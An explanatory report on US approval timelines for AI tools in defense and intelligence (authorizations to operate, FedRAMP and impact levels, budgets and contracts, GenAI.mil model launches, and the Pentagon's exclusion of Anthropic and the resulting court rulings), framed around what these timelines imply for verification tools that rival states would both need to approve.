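# How long national security agencies take to approve AI tools, and what this means for tools that rival states must both trust

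## The approvals an AI tool needs before government use

Before a soldier or an intelligence analyst can use a commercial AI tool at work, government officials have to pay for it, check the security of the computers it runs on, and accept the risk of connecting it to official networks and data. Different officials make these decisions under different rules, and any of them can block the tool. The best-documented case is the United States, where the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) has been trying since late 2025 to give about three million staff access to the leading language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

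The central approval is the authority to operate (ATO), a senior official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a particular system for a particular mission. The official who grants or refuses it is called the authorizing official. People who work with classified networks often still call the approval by an older name, accreditation.

A tool that two rival states must both accept, such as a program that checks whether each is keeping an agreement on AI, would need similar approvals from both. Each state would review the tool through its own process and at its own pace, and a change made to satisfy one could require the other to start its review again.

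### From public release to a classified workstation

ChatGPT is a useful example because the Pentagon and OpenAI, its maker, have both published dates for parts of its approval process.

An AI tool first needs funding. Program managers request it, contracting officers commit it, and the federal budget process starts a year and a half before the fiscal year it funds, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). An agency that relies on the ordinary cycle is therefore budgeting for models that nobody has built yet. Contract terms can also block a tool. In January 2026, Pentagon leaders ordered that every contract for AI services include standard wording permitting "any lawful use" within 180 days, Defense One (2026) reported. Anthropic, which makes Claude, insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.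 *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, even though officials had already said it would be added.

The next approval covers the servers. A defense official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) said that sensitive government data "cannot be on a commercial model", so engineers have to build a separate environment for it. FedRAMP, a federal programme for unclassified cloud services in general, assesses each service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. The Pentagon then grades hosting by impact level, or IL. IL4 and IL5 both cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. The stricter IL5 applies if the system counts as a "national security system", and commanders tend to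 think theirs does, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of the approval process written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. IL6 covers secret data. IL7, "a semi-official term" according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), covers the most highly classified systems.

For GenAI.mil, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. A former official who took part in such tests told Nextgov that the process was "arduous". A weakness in the environment or a lack of computing power can stop a tool at this stage. ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, passed at IL5, and the Department of War opened it to staff on 31 August 2026.

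Even when a model is securely hosted, a unit needs an authorizing official's approval to use it for a given job. The official weighs the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and can refuse or ask for more documents. Carroll notes that outside contractors may carry out the assessment, but only a government official may accept the risk. Some programs struggle to find an official who has both the right remit and the time.

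If the analyst works on a classified network, the tool must go through much of this again. The network is separate from the public internet, so the supplier has to install and run a copy of the model inside it, and an authorizing official responsible for systems there has to approve the result. Some systems also hold sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence under extra restrictions to protect sources and methods. In addition to the Pentagon's approval, these systems need a second ATO from the intelligence agencies, issued under authority that comes from the chief information officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

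On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with OpenAI and seven other firms covering IL6 and IL7. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says only that the firms "will provide resources to deploy" their products, although Breaking Defense described their AI as "now approved" for those networks. A spokesperson said some contracts were unfinished, and the department gave no date for availability. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that at a conference nearly five months later, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, was still speaking in the future tense about putting frontier models on the secret, top secret and special access networks. At the same conference Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said of computing power, "We don't have the capacity."

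Even so, some classified users seem to have had ChatGPT early. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military operations, had moved off Claude "months ago", and that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael did not say when ChatGPT arrived on Maven. If it came with the move, some people had it on a classified system before most staff could open it on the unclassified portal. Each system needs its own approval, so a model can be approved for a classified system before an unclassified one.

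An authorization to operate (ATO) is based on an assessment of the system at one point in time, and Brookings notes that major changes typically trigger a reassessment. But according to Carroll, the rules do not precisely define a "significant" change. When OpenAI releases a better model, a program manager can install the update and hope that nobody objects, or hold it back and wait months for a review. Even a system that never changes must be reviewed again, because an ATO lasts three years at most and often only one.

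### Why a new mission needs a new approval

An authorizing official approves a combination of people, procedures and software for one purpose. The process "does not accredit technology in isolation," so passing a cloud review or having an ATO from another program does not clear a product for use across government. Many program managers and suppliers believe it does, which Carroll calls a common misconception.

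It makes sense to approve each use of an AI tool separately, because an official who has accepted the risks of one use has not considered the risks of another. Suppose one office uses a language model to summarise travel rules and another uses the same model to sort intercepted messages. The second office gives the model far more sensitive data, and a wrong answer there could lead investigators to the wrong person. That office also needs different rules about who may see the output and who checks it.

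The principle does not justify everything done in its name, though. Carroll describes an invented but realistic case in which the Air Force has approved a commercial drone swarm and an Army unit wants to use it in much the same way. The Army's authorizing official struggles with the Air Force's paperwork, values different safeguards, prefers another method of assessment, and declines to accept the Air Force's assessment. The program manager then builds a second package of documents for nearly the same risk. Reciprocity, in which one organisation accepts another's security assessment, should prevent this, but Carroll finds that officials have little incentive to use it and sometimes do not know that a reusable assessment exists.

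### What the approvals protect against

Leaks are the most obvious danger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* includes a warning that information entered into a model becomes part of the system and cannot be erased. ChatGPT Mil has a separate environment largely for this reason.

Approvals also guard against tampering, by suppliers as well as spies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier may change a private customer's model without notice, but making a material change to a military system that way would break this rule. The government therefore wants some kind of check before each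 material update, even if it slows the update down.

The approvals seem to offer less protection against unreliable output. Carroll reports that assessors who know the paperwork seldom know how AI models work, and that some of the evidence they usually ask for is meaningless or impossible to produce for a model. In the same June memorandum, the White House gave defense and intelligence leaders 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which suggests they had no shared methods before.

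A long approval is therefore poor evidence of a careful review. In Carroll's drone example, the assessor sets aside one or two weeks for the review, and the finished package then sits in a queue for months. Waiting can also be dangerous, because the old version of a tool keeps running while officials examine the new one. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who "firmly believed" that civilians had died because of faulty software while the fixes waited for an ATO. That is one person's judgement, and outsiders cannot check it.

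### First entry, update and replacement

When officials, suppliers and journalists speak of "how long approval takes", they often conflate at least three durations: the time a new supplier needs to get approved, the time an approved supplier needs to install a newer model, and the time an agency needs to replace one supplier's model with another's.

ChatGPT Mil is an example of first entry, and how long its approval took depends on the starting date. One possible start is 9 February 2026, the date of OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. The Department of War announced the same plan in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Other starting points are just as defensible.

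| Clock starts | Event | Time until launch on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Commercial generative AI reaches the public (Vincent) | Nearly four years |
| 2025, month not given | The Pentagon and OpenAI form their partnership (Department of War) | Eight to twenty months |
| 9 December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Google's Gemini (Nextgov) | Almost nine months |
| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI announces the integration (OpenAI) | Nearly seven months |

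According to Carroll, authorizing officials measure approval time from the day they receive a complete package, program managers from the contract award, and contractors from the day someone clearly tells them the requirements. Each group can be right about the part of the process it sees. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline figures and found none, either for the whole process or for its stages.

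The end of the wait can also shift, because launch dates slip and some features arrive later. In June, an OpenAI official expected a launch in "early July", about five months after the wait began in February. The service opened at the end of August with chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, and more features were to follow. In September, an official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil still had no API access, which lets other software call a model directly, so any office that needed it was still waiting.

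The shortest figure cited is for updates, which Pentagon leaders limited to 30 days from a model's public release in the January 2026 strategy. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) describes this as a demand that suppliers be able to deploy their latest models within that time, and as "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports a stricter requirement, that the models actually reach users by then. Either way, the 30 days is a target, and it is plausible mainly for suppliers whose hosting and paperwork are already in place. It isn't comparable to ChatGPT's seven months, which is how long a first entry actually took. Claims of an "ATO in a day" or a "90-day authorization" call for similar caution, because Carroll finds that nearly all of them come from programs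 that had already automated their compliance work and built a relationship with an authorizing official.

The best evidence on how long it takes to replace an AI tool is the Pentagon's removal of Claude. Around the end of February 2026, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal district judge ruled in late August that the designation was "illegal and baseless", while a second case continued in another court. Michael said the transition was "about 90%" complete by 10 September, and he expected the rest by the end of the month. On that schedule, the removal would take roughly seven months from the order, close to the time ChatGPT needed to enter GenAI.mil.

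The resemblance is probably a coincidence. Michael did not say what the 90% measured, and few replacements have a cabinet department's leaders pushing for them. How fast a model can be replaced also depends on whether another approved model is ready. Michael conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on a single model, so it may have spent part of those seven months getting the successors approved. An agency already running two models on the same network could presumably switch between them much faster.

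## Funding, contracts and terms of use

A program manager who wants a second approved model in reserve has to pay for it, and getting the money can take far longer than signing the contract.

### Waiting for the budget

The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2028 starts on 1 October 2027. The military services start drafting their plans for it well over a year earlier and usually hand them to the Secretary's staff in the summer. The Secretary's staff and White House officials revise the plans over the autumn and winter. The law gives the president until the first Monday in February to send the budget to Congress, which then has about eight months to pass the spending bills.

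Suppose an office finds in January 2026 that it needs a language model to sort maintenance reports. The fiscal 2027 request is nearly finished, so the office asks for fiscal 2028 money, which it can expect on 1 October 2027 at the earliest, almost 21 months later. Congress often misses that date and passes a continuing resolution, which keeps spending near the previous year's level and generally bars new programs. A three-month resolution would bring the wait to about two years.

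Funding for quick upgrades also follows this calendar. In January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders told its acquisition portfolio managers to set aside money for these upgrades, which include new software. The set-aside begins with the fiscal 2028 budget, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

An office can avoid the wait if it already holds money that Congress appropriated for a suitable purpose, such as software or research. Moving larger sums between accounts requires the consent of congressional committees. The department's leaders have more options. In the Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth planned to draw on a central reserve and on the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law of 2025. That money helps the seven projects he named as priorities,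 including GenAI.mil, much more than it helps the office with the maintenance reports.

### Faster contracts

Once an office has money, it has several quick ways to spend it. One is an other transaction agreement, a contract that falls outside most federal procurement rules and that the Pentagon uses mainly for prototypes. If companies competed for the work and the prototype succeeds, officials can start production without another competition. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, posts a description of a problem, invites short proposals and signs these agreements with the companies it picks. It aims to do this in 60 to 90 days, though awards have often taken longer.

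The Software Acquisition Pathway, which the Pentagon set up in 2020, governs how a program runs once it has funds. Managers skip much of the paperwork that a weapons program requires. In return they must put working software into operational use within a year of first committing money, and deliver something new at least once a year after that. In March 2025 Hegseth made this the preferred pathway for software and told buyers to use other transaction agreements by default.

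Major weapons programs are the usual benchmark for slow procurement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in June 2025 that these programs expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability.

| Route | Time | Clock starts | Work outside that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary budget request | About two years | An office identifies the need | Contract, hosting, authority to operate |
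| Defense Innovation Unit solicitation | 60 to 90 days (target) | The unit seeks proposals | The prototype itself, authority to operate, money for production |
| Software Acquisition Pathway | One year (limit) | The program first commits funds | The wait for those funds |
| Major weapons program | Almost 12 years (average) | The program begins | Fielding in quantity |

Weapons programs are only a rough comparison, because they have to design and build something, while an office that licenses ChatGPT buys a finished product. The one-year software rule is the most demanding of these figures because it covers use as well as purchase. A manager on that pathway has to obtain the authority to operate within the year, but the authorizing official may have a long queue and has no duty to finish in time.

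The Pentagon's agreements with the leading AI companies show that a company can have a contract long before staff can use its tool. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, after one to OpenAI in June. Each allowed the government to spend up to $200 million, but the contract notice for OpenAI's award, a prototype other transaction agreement, committed just under $2 million at signing. OpenAI then had a contract with the Pentagon for more than fourteen months before ChatGPT Mil opened to staff. Not all of that time should be counted as delay, because the June agreement paid for prototypes and did not promise a place on GenAI.mil.

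Anthropic reached military users through existing contractors. Its government models, called Claude Gov, were running on those contractors' platforms from March 2025, four months before the company had its own award. An agency that already pays a contractor for a data platform can get a model through it without starting a new procurement. But the model's maker, the contractor and the agency may have different ideas of what the model is for.

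### What the January 2026 strategy requires

The press has read the Department of War's 30-day target in two ways, and the department's text supports the weaker reading, that suppliers must be able to deploy a new model within that time. Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a routine with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and he made this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". GovCIO reported a deadline for reaching users, possibly because Hegseth also wrote that troops must have the newest models, but he set no date for that.

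The target has a narrow scope. The time limit is counted from a model's public release, so a version built only for the government has no deadline. Hegseth named no network or minimum number of users, so deployment to one office on an unclassified system might satisfy the wording. The criterion also makes suppliers responsible for work that officials do. A company can hand over its model on the day of release, but it cannot test the government's hosting or accept the risk on an authorizing official's behalf.

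The "any lawful use" clause is much broader, because it applies to every contract under which the department buys AI services. Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to add it. On its face, the clause covers both a model's maker and a contractor that builds another company's model into its own product. Suppliers may not restrict use beyond what the law already prohibits. Holland & Knight warned that the clause would conflict with common commercial guardrails and acceptable-use policies, and that some companies might need a separate product for the military.

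Hegseth also listed authorizations to operate among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on testing, certification, contracting and data sharing. Emil Michael's office was to establish a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which would have authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" and to send other problems upward for immediate decision. The board can therefore waive the department's own procedures, including much of the detail of security review. It cannot waive an act of Congress, so it cannot change the budget calendar or the legal duty to protect federal information systems.

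All this rests on Hegseth's judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he gave no estimate of either risk. Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

### How Claude lost its access

Anthropic had already passed the security reviews when it encountered the new clause. A Pentagon security agency had cleared the company to support top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 officials authorized Claude for IL4 and IL5 data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these approvals among the undisputed facts. It also states that Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans throughout. The same terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign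 intelligence analysis.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would offer Americans little protection. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted to.

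The department held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. Michael complained that in a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to the restrictions. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made him think Anthropic might disable its software.

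There is little evidence that Anthropic wanted commanders to have to call it in the middle of an operation, although they would have good reason to reject a tool that required this. The only evidence the court found in the record was the usage terms and Michael's account of the December meeting. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Anthropic also could not technically enforce its terms, because it could not see the department's prompts or alter a model once the department was running it.

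On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

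That week the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from all department systems within 180 days, but the work was unfinished when the deadline passed. The department had come to regard the contract terms, and the company that insisted on them, as a security risk, although no security test had found a new fault in Claude.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The older law, passed in 2010 to help protect military networks, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and Congress required challenges under it to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

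Anthropic won the first case. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had misapplied the 2010 law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's email and the threat to compel Anthropic's services. She also pointed to the government's continuing talks about Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

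In that case, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin replied that the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss a hidden bias. If the lawyers are right, the problem extends to ChatGPT and Gemini, and every approval that depends on testing offers less assurance than officials might hope.

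In the second case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit sided with the government. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial harm to one company against courts managing military technology during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

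The fullest public summary of the court's reasoning is *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site that quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as deliberate subversion, in line with the surrounding words in the statute, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

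The two courts could agree about Anthropic's access to deployed models and still disagree about the danger. Anthropic cannot access a copy of Claude that the Pentagon is already running, so the Pentagon would face little danger if it were content to keep that copy. But Hegseth wanted new models within 30 days of release. That policy makes the military depend on each supplier's latest training decisions and leaves little time to check them, so the majority's argument is stronger than it would have been if the military adopted models more slowly.

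The differences between the statutes explain only part of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition, but the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. Lin found retaliation for criticism, while the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

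Either law would be a more serious obstacle for a tool that a rival state had helped to build than it was for Claude. Lin's reading of the 2010 law protected an American company that nobody could plausibly call a saboteur. A verification program with updates written partly in Beijing would be much closer to what Congress had in mind. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, the ability to change how the program works might be enough for American officials to exclude it, even after it had passed every technical review.

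The D.C. Circuit's reading may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December, and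 the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

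## Cloud security authorization for frontier models

A supplier that has a contract and has accepted the government's terms still needs a secure place to run its model. Frontier models run on large clusters of servers, so the security review mostly examines a cloud service. Reviewers check who can log in, how the company encrypts data, which staff can reach the machines, and how the company would handle a break-in. They spend little time on whether the model gives good answers.

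### How FedRAMP works

The government set up FedRAMP in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, runs it. On the programme's older route, known as Rev 5, an application has six steps:

1. The company finds a federal agency that wants the service and will sponsor it. The sponsor's staff have to read the evidence and accept the risk, so a small company may struggle to find one.
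2. The company and the sponsor choose a control baseline according to how much harm a breach would do. A control is a single security requirement, such as recording every administrator's actions. There are 156 controls at the Low baseline, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High.
3. The company puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan, which often runs to hundreds of pages.
4. An independent assessor tests whether the controls work as described and lists the weaknesses.
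5. The sponsor's authorizing official reads the results and decides whether to grant an authority to operate.
6. FedRAMP staff review the whole package and list the service on a public marketplace.

The company pays the assessor, so the assessor has some reason to please the company. The two government reviews that follow are the main check on this incentive.

Other agencies can then reuse the package without repeating the tests, though each still has to grant its own authority to operate.

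The programme was slow for most of its history. By July 2024 it had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, according to FedRAMP (2025), and more than 75 packages were waiting for its final review.

### What 20x changes

GSA announced a new route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Its biggest change is to the evidence applicants provide. Rev 5 applicants write out how they meet each control, while 20x applicants show that they meet a shorter list of security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, such as requiring staff to log in with strong multi-factor authentication. Where possible, software checks the live system and records the result in machine-readable form. These automated checks can cover every server daily, whereas an assessor working by hand might check a sample once a year.

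In the 20x pilots, a company could also apply without a sponsor, which helps a newcomer whose product no agency has tried. But without a sponsor, no agency has committed to using the product or assigned its own staff to work on the evidence, so a service could pass and be listed on the marketplace with no government users.

Automated checks work best on configuration settings. They can confirm that a server encrypts its disks, but they are little help in finding out whether a language model will reveal one user's documents in its answers to another user.

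FedRAMP has also been changing how companies update services it has already authorized. Under the older rules, a company generally needed approval before making a significant change. The newer Significant Change Notification process lets it make many changes by notifying its government customers, with more notice for bigger changes. FedRAMP began testing this on the Rev 5 route in 2025 and said the new process would remove "one of the largest barriers for government access to technology". The change matters a lot for AI because the leading companies replace their models every few months.

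### Does authorization really take five weeks?

In the summer of 2025 GSA announced that authorizations had taken "over a year on average" when the reforms began and now took about five weeks. It credited 20x with the improvement.

FedRAMP gives "under five weeks" as the typical review time for packages in its agency authorization queue, but this covers only the last of the six steps on the older route. Before that review, a company must find a sponsor, put the controls in place, pay for an assessment and win over the sponsor's authorizing official. This work commonly takes many months, and sometimes more than a year.

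The figure is believable as a measure of how long packages wait for FedRAMP's review. FedRAMP had authorized more than 100 services in six months, or about 17 a month, and had fewer than 15 waiting. At that rate a new package would wait less than four weeks. GSA did not say what the earlier figure of over a year counted, but it probably measures the same wait, because 75 packages would take a year and a half to clear at the old pace of fewer than 50 a year. The wait for review therefore seems to have fallen by about 90%, though an applicant's total time must have fallen by much less.

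The 20x pilot can't have contributed much to the rise in FedRAMP authorizations in fiscal 2025. By 30 July 2025, FedRAMP had authorized 118 services since the fiscal year began in October 2024, and only four of them, all at the Low baseline, appear to have come through the pilot. GSA gave the total that month as 114, apparently leaving those four out, and said this was more than double the number for all of fiscal 2024. By August the total was 124.

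The backlog also inflated the 2025 numbers. Companies had submitted 69 Rev 5 packages in the fiscal year by late July, only slightly more than the 67 in the previous record year. If FedRAMP authorized 114 services on that route, at least 45 of them must have come from packages that were already waiting when the year began, and it can't repeat that total without a backlog to draw on.

FedRAMP did all this with fewer people. The Trump administration cut its staff and budget in 2025, and ProPublica reported in 2026 that about two dozen employees remained, with a budget of $10 million a year. A small team could have become faster by dropping checks that only repeated the sponsor's work, or by reviewing less carefully. It is impossible to tell which from the number of authorizations.

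### OpenAI and the AI priority track

On 12 August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers asked FedRAMP to prioritize AI chat services, and FedRAMP agreed within a week. GSA promised that the new process would cut the timeline "from months to a few weeks", but admitted that the work would delay FedRAMP's other projects.

The FedRAMP (2025) criteria took effect on 18 August. A service had to be a conversational AI tool for routine use by federal workers, with business features such as single sign-on and a guarantee that customers' data would stay separate. It also needed a place on GSA's main purchasing schedule and either demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the council. The company had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

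The two-month condition is a requirement for applicants, not a promise by the government. It favours companies that have already done most of the preparation, because a company that needed a year to rebuild its systems would not qualify.

ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, was the first service on the list. OpenAI planned to complete a 20x Low authorization by early November 2025, which suggests that FedRAMP accepted the service around the start of September. A Low authorization would have been of limited use because agencies generally want at least Moderate for sensitive information. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 that ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API had reached 20x Moderate.

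That was a little over eight months after the priority track opened. OpenAI had the council's recommendation, extra help from FedRAMP staff and a process designed for companies like it, so eight months is probably a better guide than five weeks for a well-prepared AI company. It is still an imperfect guide, because FedRAMP caused some of the delay. The pilot offered only Low authorizations in August 2025, and no company could have reached Moderate through it that autumn, however fast it worked.

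OpenAI noted that use of the service was still "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions". Some features also arrived after the authorization. Codex Cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding tool, was to follow "soon".

### What the Pentagon adds at IL4 and IL5

The Pentagon accepts FedRAMP's work as a starting point and adds its own requirements. The Defense Information Systems Agency checks that the added requirements are met and issues a provisional authorization, which any part of the department can reuse.

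At IL4 the department adds a few dozen controls to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. The supplier must normally keep the data on American territory and vet the staff who can access it. Traffic passes through connection points where the department watches for attacks and can cut the service off.

IL5 has stricter rules about who can share servers. The department has traditionally required IL5 systems to be physically separate from those of customers outside the federal government, so a supplier could not use its ordinary commercial servers. Amazon and Microsoft built separate government regions. Google instead uses software to isolate government data inside its commercial cloud. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, argued in Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that this lets Google get new commercial software accredited faster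 than its competitors. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because a company with one set of servers does not have to install and test everything twice.

The Pentagon has tightened its rules on who can maintain its cloud systems. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China, supervised by American escorts, to help maintain them. Microsoft stopped within days, and Defense Secretary Hegseth banned the practice. Under such a rule, a verification tool that American and Chinese engineers maintained together could not run on the Pentagon's cloud, even if both governments wanted it to.

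The extra requirements help explain why the Pentagon could not simply adopt the version of ChatGPT that FedRAMP had authorized. Both FedRAMP Moderate and IL5 cover controlled unclassified information. A health official can therefore put such information into ChatGPT Enterprise, but a defense official had to wait for engineers to build ChatGPT Mil. The Pentagon has some reason to be stricter, because a foreign intelligence service could work out where forces are going from thousands of documents about fuel, spare parts and travel, even if each one is dull by itself.

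### Promised and actual dates on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil with Gemini on 9 December 2025. Google had a head start because its cloud already held FedRAMP High and IL5 authorizations, according to Google Cloud (2025). The quick launch is therefore weak evidence of how long those authorizations took.

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was supposed to be next. The department announced the agreement on 22 December 2025 in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In January, Hegseth said that Grok would "go live later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It went live on 31 August 2026, 252 days after the announcement and seven months later than Hegseth had said.

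ChatGPT followed a similar course. The department announced it on 9 February 2026 without a launch date. In May, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said that more models would arrive "within the next few months" (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's Mohammed Husain gave a more precise forecast of "early July", cited on 16 June in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). ChatGPT Mil opened on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks later than Husain expected.

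Husain was forecasting less than a month ahead, and OpenAI was working on the project every day. The company still misjudged the timing badly, so outsiders have good reason to put little weight on launch dates that officials give half a year ahead.

Neither the department nor the companies have explained the delays. A former defense official told Nextgov that preparing a model for the portal includes finding computing power, tracking users and their different security conditions, compiling the data the model will draw on and anticipating what people will ask. Grok and ChatGPT became available on the same day although their agreements were seven weeks apart. They may have been waiting for the same reviewers or servers, or officials may have held back the one that was ready first so that both could launch together.

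### Which models arrived, and how old they were

The age of the model inside ChatGPT Mil is the right figure to compare with the Pentagon's 30-day target, not the 203 days since the product was announced.

The Department of War did not name the model. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that users had "5.4 Terra" at launch and would "soon" get GPT-5.6 Terra. In saying "5.4 Terra", the source was probably applying a new label to an older model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* calls the versions Thinking and Pro, and the company introduced the name Terra with GPT-5.6, for a mid-priced model between the powerful Sol and the fast Luna.

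OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in early March 2026, so the model was nearly six months old when Pentagon staff first got it. It was also out of date, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by late April and GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). GPT-5.4 came out about a month after the February announcement, so OpenAI must have chosen it while the project was under way. OpenAI then presumably stopped changing the model so that the security reviewers had a fixed version to test.

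Even GPT-5.6 had been public for 53 days at launch, so it would have missed the target. OpenAI and the department do not appear to have announced when GPT-5.6 reached the portal.

Gemini did much better, and it is a fairer test of the 30-day policy because Google was already on the portal. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and GenAI.mil users had full access in late April, which Dahut described as "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers". Some had used a preview for several weeks before that. Google may have come close to the 30-day target if the preview counts as deployment, but full access took nearly twice that long.

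The approval time for Grok cannot be calculated because the Department of War described its reasoning modes and workspaces but gave no version number. The same problem affects Gemini at the December launch, because "Gemini for Government" names a package whose models change.

Updates on other government services give a sense of what is possible:

| Model | Government service | Time from public release |
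|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT Enterprise (FedRAMP Moderate) | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | Amazon's GovCloud | 46 days |
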